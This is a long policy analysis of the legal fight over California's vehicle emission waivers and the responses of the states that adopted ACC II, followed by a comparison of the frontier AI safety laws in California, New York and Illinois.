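A final win for California in Washington would not bring back ACC II, because in that case Howell has no power over the 2025 resolutions. The win would give the eleven states a useful precedent on what a waiver is, but it would not bind the court in California.

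On October 15 California asked the district court for a final ruling voiding EPA's actions (Chiem 2026, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*). EPA had meanwhile appealed the injunction to the D.C. Circuit, arguing that Howell had intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Fuel-industry groups filed a brief arguing that judicial review is barred (Setty, November 2, 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*).

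The appeal will probably depend on whether the label and the report are separate steps. EPA says it made one decision about what to send to Congress, and it did announce the label and the report together. It also relies on *Mullin v. Doe*, a 2026 immigration case in which the Supreme Court read a bar on reviewing a "determination" to include the steps leading up to it. Howell answered that the immigration law barred review of any determination "with respect to" its subject, while the CRA bars review only of what an agency does "under this chapter". This is a fair reading of the CRA's narrower text, but her separation of the two steps is still the part of the ruling most open to attack, and looks much more vulnerable than her conclusion that waivers are orders.

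### The claim that fuel-economy law already forbids the rules

Even if California has a valid waiver, carmakers can still argue, as they did in court in Vermont and California, that the 1975 fuel-economy law bars California's greenhouse gas rules because they are "related to" fuel-economy standards. Two trial judges rejected this argument in 2007, but their decisions do not bind other judges.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the federal fuel-economy standards, adopted the objection in 2019. It treated ZEV quotas as void along with greenhouse gas limits, because a quota raises the average fuel economy of the cars a manufacturer sells. It would have allowed state limits on refrigerant leaking from car air conditioners, because the leakage warms the climate but is unrelated to fuel economy. NHTSA repealed this position under Biden, concluding that Congress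 had not given it the power to issue binding rules on what the 1975 law preempts.

California's best argument comes from the law's history. The 1975 act required the government to consider other vehicle standards when setting fuel-economy standards, and it listed California standards that had a waiver among them. In 1977, Congress strengthened California's waiver power, and the House committee discussed how strict emission standards affected fuel use. It would be odd for Congress to do this if it thought the 1975 act had outlawed such standards.

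This history supports state greenhouse gas standards less than it supports smog standards. The California standards that Congress knew about in 1975 changed fuel economy only as a side effect, whereas a carbon dioxide limit can be converted into miles per gallon almost exactly. The reference to California also applied only to a procedure for model years 1978 to 1980, and Congress removed it in 1994 when it reorganised the statute. The Vermont court thought the reorganisation was not meant to change the law's substance, but a court that gave more weight to the words "related to" could well disagree.

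If the objection succeeded, it would remove greenhouse gas limits and probably ZEV quotas in every adopting state, but not ordinary smog limits. That would be harder to reverse than an EPA withdrawal, because no later EPA administrator could waive the 1975 fuel-economy law. The law blocks state rules whenever a federal fuel-economy standard is in effect, however lenient that standard is. A federal standard might therefore override an enforceable state standard even if carmakers pay no penalty for violating the federal one.

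### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In December 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and that new vehicles contribute to the danger. The Clean Air Act requires such a finding before EPA can limit these gases from cars. EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, along with the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

The repeal did not cancel any waiver. With no federal greenhouse gas limits left, California can more easily show that its standards are at least as protective as the federal ones. The repeal also made the waivers more important, because California's limits and other states' copies of them became the main rules on greenhouse gases from new cars sold in the United States.

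It may still give opponents a new argument. EPA has usually judged whether California's standards are consistent with Section 202(a) by looking at cost, technology and time. But the trucking groups in the case on hold since 2023 argue that because Section 202(a) does not let EPA require electric vehicles, California can't require them either. If the section does not cover greenhouse gases, the same reasoning would rule out any California limit on them. For this argument to succeed, courts would have to accept a much broader meaning of "consistent" than the one EPA has applied for decades.

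States might use the repeal to argue that if greenhouse gases fall outside the federal vehicle program, the ban on state standards does not cover them either. Any state could then set its own limits without a waiver. The ban's wording makes this argument difficult, because it applies to "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles", whether or not EPA regulates the gas in question. A state that won would still have to overcome the fuel-economy law.

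## What the adopting states did after the revocation

When President Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12, 2025, the other states' copies of the cancelled rules became unenforceable too. By then, more than half of the states with ACC II had eased at least one of those rules on their own.

### How the suspension reached other states

Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Purpose and applicability* (2023), the ACC II standards "shall not be operative in New Jersey" until California has a waiver for them. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Advanced Clean Cars II Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) repeats this condition and adds that federal standards would apply in the meantime.

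New Jersey's regulation doesn't cover the case where California gets a waiver and then loses it, as happened with the ACC II waiver after about six months. *Regulatory Whiplash for Heavy-Duty Vehicle and Engine Manufacturers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Van Ness Feldman, describes the resolutions as treating the waivers "as if they had never taken effect". On that wording, California never had a waiver, so New Jersey's condition was never met. If a court voids the resolutions, the waiver comes back and New Jersey's rule becomes operative again without a new vote in the state.

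Other states are in the same position, even if their regulations don't state this explicitly. Delaware's ACC II rule is still in its administrative code, but the state's environment department has told car dealers that they don't have to comply, according to Delaware House Republicans' *What’s the Status of Delaware’s Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate?* (2026).

### What the states could still do

The resolutions did not affect California's older car standards. ACC I was still in effect in June 2026, according to Shepardson's *U.S. EPA sends California emissions rules to Congress for potential reversal*. States that had adopted only the older rules, such as Pennsylvania, lost no rules they were enforcing.

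States can also spend their own money. Massachusetts promised grants for electric school buses, waste trucks and public fleets, and for chargers at apartment buildings and workplaces. e-mc2.gr's *As California’s Emissions Rules Faces Court Battles, States Scramble* reports that other states raised rebates, tightened limits on the carbon content of fuels, or acted against pollution in places where trucks gather. California still requires state and local government fleets to buy zero-emission trucks, but it has dropped this requirement for large private fleets and trucks that serve ports.

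Subsidies are an expensive substitute for a sales quota. Suppose people in a state buy 300,000 new cars a year, 15% of them electric, and a $6,000 rebate would raise that share to 30%. The state has to pay the rebate on all 90,000 electric cars, which costs $540 million a year, and half of the money goes to people who would have bought one anyway. Under a quota, manufacturers and their customers pay for the change instead of the state.

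### Pauses, delays and refusals

The table covers the 11 states that adopted ACC II. Massachusetts appears twice because it eased its truck and car rules separately. "Trucks" refers mainly to Advanced Clean Trucks, the sales quota for heavier vehicles.

| Date | State | Governor | Response | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 4, 2025 | Maryland | Wes Moore, Democrat | Delayed enforcement for cars and trucks | Pressure from manufacturers, too little infrastructure |
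| April 2025 | Massachusetts (trucks) | Maura Healey, Democrat | Two-year reprieve, model years 2025 and 2026 | Makers could not comply, federal policy was uncertain |
| By May 1, 2025 | Delaware | Matt Meyer, Democrat | Governor opposed the car quota, but the rule stayed on the books | Consumer choice |
| May 2025 | Vermont | Phil Scott, Republican | Paused cars and trucks through 2026 | Too few chargers, immature truck technology |
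| May 2025 | Oregon | Tina Kotek, Democrat | Stopped truck penalties, model years 2025 and 2026 | Shortage of new trucks |
| May 23, 2025 | Massachusetts (cars) | Maura Healey, Democrat | Paused the quota, model years 2026 and 2027 | More time for carmakers to invest |
| By June 2, 2025 | New York | Kathy Hochul, Democrat | Paused penalties for trucks (2025 and 2026) and cars (2026 and 2027) | Congress's action on the waivers |
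| June 6, 2025 | Washington | Bob Ferguson, Democrat | Paused parts of the car and truck rules for six months, later extended to June 2026 | Congress's action on the waivers |
| June 25, 2025 | New Jersey | Phil Murphy, Democrat | Eased the truck rule for model year 2025, later also 2026 | Unresolved legal questions |
| No start due in 2025 | Colorado, New Mexico, Rhode Island | All Democrats | Rules on the books, starting with model year 2027 | None needed yet |

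None of these states seems to have repealed ACC II. *California Clean Vehicles Rules* (2026), a review by another law firm, Alston & Bird, counts 12 jurisdictions that had adopted ACC II as of April 2026, which matches the 11 states plus the District of Columbia.

Only New Jersey made its decision after the president signed the revocation, but the earlier decisions were not necessarily all voluntary. Massachusetts paused its car quota the day after the Senate voted, and New York and Washington also acted between that vote and the signature. The Washington Department of Ecology said the state was responding to Congress in *Ecology Director Casey Sixkiller responds to federal attempts* (2025).

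The decisions from April to mid-May are better evidence that states had doubts of their own. Maryland and Massachusetts acted before either chamber of Congress voted, and Vermont and Oregon acted before the Senate did. EPA had already sent the waivers to Congress in February, so these states knew they might lose the rules anyway. But the governors and agencies mostly gave practical reasons. Scott said Vermont had nowhere near enough chargers, according to CCJ's *Vermont, Oregon pause adoption of California emission regs*. In December 2024, before Trump took office, New York had already offered leniency to public agencies buying snowplows and street-cleaning vehicles, according to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Revised Limited Enforcement Discretion Related to the Advanced Clean Trucks* (2024).

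The truck quota caused trouble first because manufacturers could meet it by selling fewer diesel trucks. Suppose the quota is 10% and a manufacturer can find buyers for only 40 electric trucks in a state. Unless it buys credits or carries a deficit, it can sell only 400 trucks there in total, even if customers want 1,000. OPIS's *Maryland and Massachusetts Postpone Zero-Emission Mandate for Trucks* reports that some manufacturers limited diesel sales in Massachusetts. Transport Topics' *Oregon, Vermont Halt Zero-Emission Truck Mandates* reports that some limited diesel sales in Oregon and others paused them. Massachusetts, Vermont and Oregon therefore gave relief only if manufacturers kept supplying diesel trucks.

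The retreat was more bipartisan than adoption had been. Vermont's Governor Scott was the only Republican governor among these states, and Democratic legislative leaders there told his administration that they did not "believe a delay is necessary", according to Inside Climate News' *Vermont’s Governor Delays Electric Car Mandates, Part of State’s Climate Plan*. Democratic governors elsewhere did much the same as Scott. Governors and agencies usually granted the relief, while bills made little progress. Oregon's legislature rejected a delay shortly before the state's environment agency stopped enforcing the truck rule. Two bills to roll back Delaware's program stalled in committee, according to the Sierra Club's *2025 Legislative Session* (2025). A New York bill to postpone ACC II until 2028 was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

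### Why states paused the rules without changing them

Section 177 did not allow states to lower the quota themselves, but they could decline to collect penalties because their enforcement doesn't have to match California's.

The pauses in Massachusetts and New York leave the schedule unchanged, so when they end, the quota for model year 2028 will be 51%, if the rule is enforceable by then. Massachusetts lets manufacturers earn credits during the pause and carry them forward, which gives them some reason to keep selling electric cars. According to MassDEP's *Enforcement Discretion for Advanced Clean Cars II Requirements* (2025), the state's relief covers only the annual sales quota, not the exhaust limits in ACC II.

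Some states kept their paused rules up to date. Washington finished amending its truck rules on the same day it extended its pause, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Manufacturer guidance update*. It could not enforce the rules at the time, but they had to keep matching California's to be of any use if the waivers came back.

New Jersey's order of June 25 drew the objection that the state was granting flexibility on a standard that no longer existed. NJBIA, a business association, pointed out that no court had blocked the resolutions. The order was still useful because manufacturers could have to comply for trucks they have already sold if the states win their lawsuit, and they can see from the order how much New Jersey would require. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Advanced Clean Trucks (ACT) Rule* cites the unsettled litigation as the reason for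 extending the order to model year 2026.

Winning the lawsuit might not restore the quota everywhere. Delaware's environment department has said it would consider revising its rule if the states won, and Meyer opposes the quota. Maryland, the first state to delay enforcement, did not join California's suit, according to The BayNet's *Maryland Advanced Clean Cars II Rule*. A win would still revive Maryland's rule.

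### California falls back on its older rules

Governor Gavin Newsom answered the resolutions in June 2025 with an executive order reaffirming the goal of 100% zero-emission car sales by 2035. He told CARB to keep pursuing the aims of the cancelled rules and to develop new rules. When the state bought vehicles or awarded funding, CARB was also to favour manufacturers that still certified to the cancelled standards. The purchasing preference relies on the state's power as a customer, so it is probably safer from preemption than a sales rule, though much weaker.

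CARB still had to decide which new vehicles it would certify for sale. In August 2025, according to Van Ness Feldman, it offered manufacturers four routes while the litigation continued:

- comply with the cancelled rules
- comply with the Clean Truck Partnership, if they had signed it
- comply with the California rules that came before the cancelled ones
- comply with the current federal rules

CARB reserved the right to revoke certificates issued under the last two routes if a court struck down the resolutions. A manufacturer could sell cars built to the older or federal standards, but it risked later losing certification for those cars.

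CARB then readopted the older ACC I-era car standards by emergency rule, making them California's official fallback. They would otherwise have expired in 2026 and left a gap where ACC II should have begun. Reichmuth (2026) points out in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)* that California designed some of these standards as early as 2004 and that carmakers already meet them. The standards mainly limit backsliding and, according to Grist, won't force carmakers to cut greenhouse gases any further.

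California's emergency rules don't automatically apply in other states. If another state's regulation also ended the older limits with model year 2025, the state would have to restore them itself. Manufacturers could then argue that the state owed them two years' notice. The state could reply that it was continuing a standard they had met for years, and that California's existing waiver covered it.

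The federal government has also challenged the fallback in court. In March 2026 the Transportation Department sued CARB, claiming that California's ZEV and greenhouse gas rules violate the 1975 fuel-economy law. California could lose this case even if it keeps all its remaining waivers.

### The plan for a successor

By October 2025 CARB had stopped claiming that it could enforce ACC II. Its deputy executive officer, Christopher Grundler, told a workshop that month, "We cannot enforce these rules at the moment", according to Axios' *EV mandates fade as California, others plot new clean air strategy* (2025). CARB was starting work on a replacement, now called Drive Forward, which it hoped to have in place by 2027 for model year 2031. Its chair, Lauren Sanchez, said the 2035 deadline would be "a very active area of discussion" and welcomed the time to rethink it.

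That schedule leaves other states little time. The production period for model year 2031 can begin on January 2, 2030, so a state that wants to start when California does has to adopt the new rule by January 2, 2028. If CARB finishes late in 2027, other states will have a few weeks or months to hold their own proceedings. Five states did this in four months for ACC II. But in June 2026, Alston & Bird expected that CARB was still several years from proposing specific obligations. If so, the 2031 start would be delayed. California will also need a waiver, and its opponents will argue that the Congressional Review Act forbids one for any rule that resembles ACC II.

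### The Clean Truck Partnership

California had tried to protect its truck standards in advance with a contract. In July 2023, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) signed the Clean Truck Partnership with ten manufacturers, including Daimler, Volvo, PACCAR, Cummins, Ford and General Motors, and their trade association. The companies promised to meet California's truck standards "regardless of whether any other entity challenges California’s authority", according to CARB's *CARB and truck and engine manufacturers announce unprecedented partnership*. In return, CARB promised more time to comply, changes to some of its rules and help with charging infrastructure. The agreement also restricted the companies from challenging California's rules or supporting challenges in other states, according to Van Ness Feldman.

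The promise burdened manufacturers little in 2023, when EPA had just granted a waiver for the truck quota and seemed likely to grant others. After June 2025, it obliged them to follow rules that the federal government said were void. On August 7, the Justice Department ordered several truck makers to stop complying with the agreement. Four days later, Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo sued CARB in federal court, saying they had been "caught in the crossfire". The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the agreement as a possible antitrust violation, and the four companies promised the commission that they would abandon it and not sign similar deals with states.

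CARB sued the same four companies for breach of contract on October 27. It filed in California state court, where it had a better chance, according to E&E News' *California sues truck-makers for breaching zero-emission sales agreement*. It asked the court to order the companies to perform the contract. If the court refused, CARB wanted compensation for what it had spent or given up in reliance on the deal, or to have the contract undone. The Climate Litigation Database's *California Air Resources Board v. Daimler Truck North America, LLC* lists these fallback requests, which a court could grant without making anyone sell an electric truck.

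CARB's lawsuit helped the manufacturers win a preliminary injunction within days. To get one, they had to show that they faced real and immediate harm, and the suit created that harm. On October 31 Judge Dena Coggins barred CARB and Newsom from enforcing the partnership, finding that the companies had raised serious questions about whether the Clean Air Act preempts the agreement. She refused to block CARB's regulations or Newsom's order because the companies had not shown that these would cause them irreparable harm, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board*. CARB said it was pleased that its certification program could continue, FreightWaves' *Judge blocks CARB's Clean Truck Partnership enforcement* reports.

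Both sides have since asked Coggins to decide the case without a trial. The manufacturers and the federal government argue that a state can't enforce by contract what federal law stops it from enforcing by regulation. According to Law360's *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board*, CARB replies that the resolutions were unconstitutional, so the regulations should still apply. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Chiem (2026) reported on the latest federal filing.

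The manufacturers' preemption argument is strong where the contract repeats a cancelled regulation. If a state could avoid the federal ban on any standard by having companies sign it first, the ban would be much weaker. California's best answer is that the companies chose to sign and received something in return. A private customer can enforce a truck maker's promise about emissions, but CARB was also the companies' regulator, and it offered changes to its own rules as part of the deal.

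Even before a final ruling, the partnership has shown that a contract gives a state little protection when the other party wants to leave and has the federal government's backing. The four companies accounted for 99.9% of US retail sales of the heaviest class of truck in 2024, according to Transport Topics, so California had no other large suppliers to turn to. The agreement would also have done little for the other adopting states, because they had not signed it and had no contract of their own to enforce.

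### How manufacturers responded

Grist reported in autumn 2026 that carmakers had been mostly silent about their plans, including whether they would keep preparing to meet ACC II in case a court revived it. Their silence makes sense because they could face a 51% requirement for model year 2028 or no requirement at all.

The effect of losing the waivers is also hard to separate from that of other federal changes. The federal tax credits for electric cars ended on September 30, 2025, less than four months after Trump signed the resolutions. The law that ended them also removed the penalties for missing the federal fuel-economy standard, a change Automotive Fleet described while the bill was still in the Senate.

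Comparing states can help separate the effect of losing the credits and penalties, which applied in every state, from the effect of losing ACC II, which applied only in the states that had adopted it. If a carmaker cancels an electric model nationwide, the loss of the credits is at least as likely a cause as the loss of the quota. If it keeps the model but sends a smaller share of its output to Massachusetts and a larger share to Texas, the loss of the quota is the better explanation. JATO's 2025 sales figures showed much slower growth in ZEV states than elsewhere, but they can't settle the question because they stop at the end of September, when the credits expired. For most of that period, the cars on sale were 2025 models, which ACC I still covered.

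The evidence for trucks is more direct, and it concerns diesel as well as electric models. The four manufacturers said they could not plan production without knowing which vehicles they would be allowed to sell. Cummins delayed its new X15 diesel engine and blamed regulatory uncertainty, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The uncertainty also affects buyers. California's public fleets must keep buying zero-emission trucks, but manufacturers no longer have an enforceable duty to build them, and Alston & Bird warns that those fleets may find fewer models at higher prices.

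## How state frontier AI laws spread without a copying rule

Unlike states that copy California's car standards, states that regulate frontier AI don't depend on California. No federal statute bars them from regulating the companies that train the most capable AI models, so they need no waiver and can write their own text. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law since September 2025, and the three texts are very similar, although nothing required them to be.

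### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

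A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

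CARB's car standards limit emissions in grams per mile, but SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The table compares the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, with SB 53 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

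| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same thresholds as California |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one and review it yearly | The same, but "in detail" | The same |
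| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
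| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The information on California's penalty comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The start dates come from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

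New York and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents and publish a short report on each new model, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers, which leaves a gap in enforcement against smaller ones. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the RAISE Act as covering only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The statute's wording also covers smaller developers, but the description is close to right in practice because those penalties don't apply to them.

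The Future of Privacy Forum compares the frontier rules of only the other three states, not Connecticut, whose SB 5 is sometimes suggested as a fourth frontier law. It cites SB 5 instead for requiring employers to say whether a mass layoff is related to their use of AI. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois the third state to impose frontier rules on large AI developers, even though Illinois acted in July 2026, after SB 5.

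### Copying by choice

Ideas also came from outside California. New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. In July, State Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, proposed amendments that strengthened his bill's transparency and whistleblower rules.

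Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York soon used it to revise its own RAISE Act. Hochul had objected that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it only after legislators agreed to change it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the changes replaced much of the text with California's but kept several New York provisions. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026.

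Illinois legislators had more than one model to choose from. In February 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which followed California closely enough to propose a public computing service named ILCompute after California's planned CalCompute. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined frontier duties with rules for chatbots. The law that passed, SB 315, shares its title and most of its design with Edly-Allen's bill.

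The definitions of catastrophic risk in the three laws match almost word for word, down to "theft by false pretense" in the list of crimes. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne 2026) concludes that the laws appear to be an intentionally coordinated set. The shared wording shows copying, but it is weaker evidence of a joint plan. New York adopted California's text because its governor disliked part of her legislature's bill.

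Copying also made political sense, because a legislator who proposes California's text can tell AI companies that they already follow it and can avoid an argument over every definition. The text was also fairly mild. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that none of the later state bills it examined kept this requirement. It concludes that the most demanding proposals failed while those closer to industry practice became law.

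### How the vehicle comparison holds up

Illinois's audit requirement is the clearest difference from the vehicle system. California legislators added third-party audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed them, and New York also dropped them from the RAISE Act, but Illinois enacted them. The identical-standards rule for cars prevents a state from reviving an idea that California has rejected. No such rule applies to AI laws, and other states may follow Illinois. A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, also requires audits, and Virginia has ordered a study of how to license the auditors.

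The lack of an identical-standards rule will matter more when one state changes its law. Under such a rule, New York lost its ZEV quota in the 1990s because California had repealed the original. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. There will probably be pressure to raise it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If California raised it to 10^27, New York and Illinois could still enforce their laws at 10^26. Each state's law is therefore more secure against changes elsewhere, but the three laws could diverge even if no state intends it.

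States also choose their own lead times for AI laws, whereas carmakers get two years' notice. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. New York allowed nine months after its final amendments, and Illinois allowed nearly 18 months for frameworks and audits. Short notice is easier to justify for publishing a document than for redesigning an engine, although large developers may need more time to find qualified auditors.

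Most states adopted California's car standards through an agency, but all three AI laws are statutes, so a new governor's appointees can't repeal them. But New York's law lets an office in its Department of Financial Services write rules, so some later changes there may not need a legislative vote.

The lack of a federal ban helps these laws, but the Constitution still limits how far a state can burden interstate commerce. The Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas, urges caution about state laws on how companies train models, and compares training to a car's engine. Congress banned most states from regulating car engines in 1967, but it has not done the same for AI training, so a company that sued would have to rely on the Constitution. Such a challenge became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court refused in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* to block a California law that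 bars the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms it affects are in other states. The AI laws could still lose on this point, because a rule about what people sell in California is easier to defend than one about what a company does in a laboratory elsewhere.

### Why a second state adds little coverage

A vehicle standard covers only the cars sold in the states that adopt it, so each new adopter increases the share of the market the standard covers. But a developer that publishes a safety framework on its website for California has published it for everyone. If the framework commits the company to test before release whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, the company tests the model once, and users in Texas get whatever protection the test provides. The company could write a weaker framework for Texas, but this would save it very little.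 State frontier AI laws also have no fleet average that would let a company offset a safer model in one state with a more dangerous one in another, so the leakage that weakened state greenhouse gas rules has no close equivalent.

So California's law alone probably covered nearly all the large US developers. According to Crowell & Moring, the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, in effect every major frontier developer in the world. New York therefore added few companies, if any, when it copied the duty to publish a framework, and the companies did not need a second framework.

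New York and Illinois did add enforcement. Suppose a large developer breaks its own framework twice, and each state counts each failure as one violation. The maximum penalty for the second failure is $1 million under California's law alone, but $7 million under all three laws ($1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other states). That is still only 1.4% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, so it may matter more that New York's or Illinois's attorney general can sue if California's is reluctant to sue a major local employer.

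Further adoptions also protect the duty against repeal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each law has a 20% chance of being repealed or struck down over the next few years, and that these chances are independent. With one law, there is a 20% chance that the duty disappears. With three, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now add a 30% chance that Congress overrides all of them at once:

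- one law: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44% chance that nothing is left
- three laws: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.008 = about 31%

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from Congress. A fourth or fifth state's law would barely reduce that risk except by changing how Congress votes, though that effect could be important. Dunne notes that a bipartisan draft bill in the House would make the three states' approach federal law.

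A later state can also have a large effect by adding new duties. Illinois has about 4% of the US population, but its audits will examine frameworks that apply to a company's models everywhere, and the company has to publish a summary of the results. A state with 4% of the car market could not have a comparable effect. New York's deadline in effect gives a company 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, to investigate an incident before telling any government.

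*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* objects that states can't serve as laboratories if one or two large ones force companies to follow the strictest rules nationwide. Its description of the mechanism is mostly right, though a state may not have to be very large to have this effect. Its conclusion is more debatable, because the strictest rules may not be much of a burden if a company can meet all three laws with one framework, one audit and a faster incident report.

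Lawyers disagree about how burdensome the three states' laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine says the states have set a de facto national compliance standard, while Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork. Each description fits part of the laws, because the safety duties are nearly uniform but developers must file paperwork separately in each state. All three states require a summary of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, by default every three months, so a company files 12 summaries a year instead of four. It can presumably send the same text to each state, and may negotiate a different schedule.

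Each law also lets developers comply through a federal rule that the state accepts as equivalent. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

### When state borders matter again

The argument that one state is enough assumes that developers will keep operating in that state. A company can withdraw its service if complying costs more than the state's customers are worth.

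Suppose a developer makes $500 million a year in profit from American users, and a state's audit rule would cost it $3 million a year. A state with 4% of those users provides $20 million of that profit, so the developer stays and complies. A state with 0.2% provides $1 million, so the developer might leave. But if ten states of that size passed the same rule, they would provide $10 million together and one audit would satisfy all of them, so the developer would stay. In this case, each new state that adopts the rule adds to the market share it covers, as with car emission standards.

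A company that stops offering its models in a state may still be subject to that state's law if it has staff there. New York's act, for example, covers models developed in the state as well as those deployed or operating there. This kind of coverage gives California particular leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there, and moving their researchers would be much harder than blocking users in a small state.

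How far an AI law reaches beyond its state also depends on whether companies can confine its duties to that state, and one law may contain some duties that they can confine and some that they can't. New York's original bill would have barred the release of some models. A developer could have complied by withholding a model from New Yorkers and selling it everywhere else, so the ban might have protected few people outside the state, and each further state with the same ban would have extended the protection to its own residents. Rules about how a chatbot treats children can work in a similar way, because a company can change the chatbot's behaviour according to where the user is.

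Conflicting laws would also force developers to treat states separately. If one state required a company to publish its full test results on biological weapons and another made publishing them illegal, no single document could satisfy both. The current laws avoid some of these conflicts by letting companies make redactions needed to comply with other state or federal laws. Conflicting rules on how a model behaves would be harder to resolve, because the company would have to run different versions in different states or stop offering the model in one of them. This resembles the "third vehicle" problem that Congress tried to prevent for cars.

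A second state can also extend coverage by lowering the thresholds. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue doesn't need a framework under any of the three laws, but it would need one if Massachusetts passed a version with a $100 million threshold.

### Does adoption follow party control?

Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists two sponsors of the California bill, both Democrats, and a final Senate vote of 29–8, close to the chamber's party split. The Trump administration has treated state AI laws as a partisan issue. According to *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), the administration defends its plan to override them by warning of "woke" laws in blue states, including the RAISE Act.

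But many Republicans in Illinois supported SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Tech Jacks Solutions, an AI consultancy, gives the votes as 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Democrats held 78 House seats, so if those figures are right, at least 32 Republicans voted for the bill. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law without criticising it. No vote in Congress on ACC II's waiver came close to this level of agreement.

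Republicans have also written frontier bills. State Representative Sarah Lightner introduced one in Michigan in 2025, and Representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in Utah in 2026. Fiefia's bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), used the same 10^26 threshold as the three enacted laws and placed its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in revenue. These developers would have had to publish a public safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to reach minors would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers could have sued.

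HB 286 passed a House committee without a dissenting vote. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. The letter may not have been decisive, but the committee vote makes it hard to argue that Utah's Republicans had simply rejected the idea. The bill did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting Republican senator in a June primary, with 69.5% of the vote, though the voters may have cared more about other issues.

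When Republican states retreated from California's car rules, governors such as Jan Brewer in Arizona opposed the rules on their own account, saying they cost too much. In Utah, the best-documented opposition to the frontier AI bill came from the Republican administration in Washington. If that opposition stopped the bill, Republican states might start passing frontier AI laws under a different president, or if this one changed his mind.

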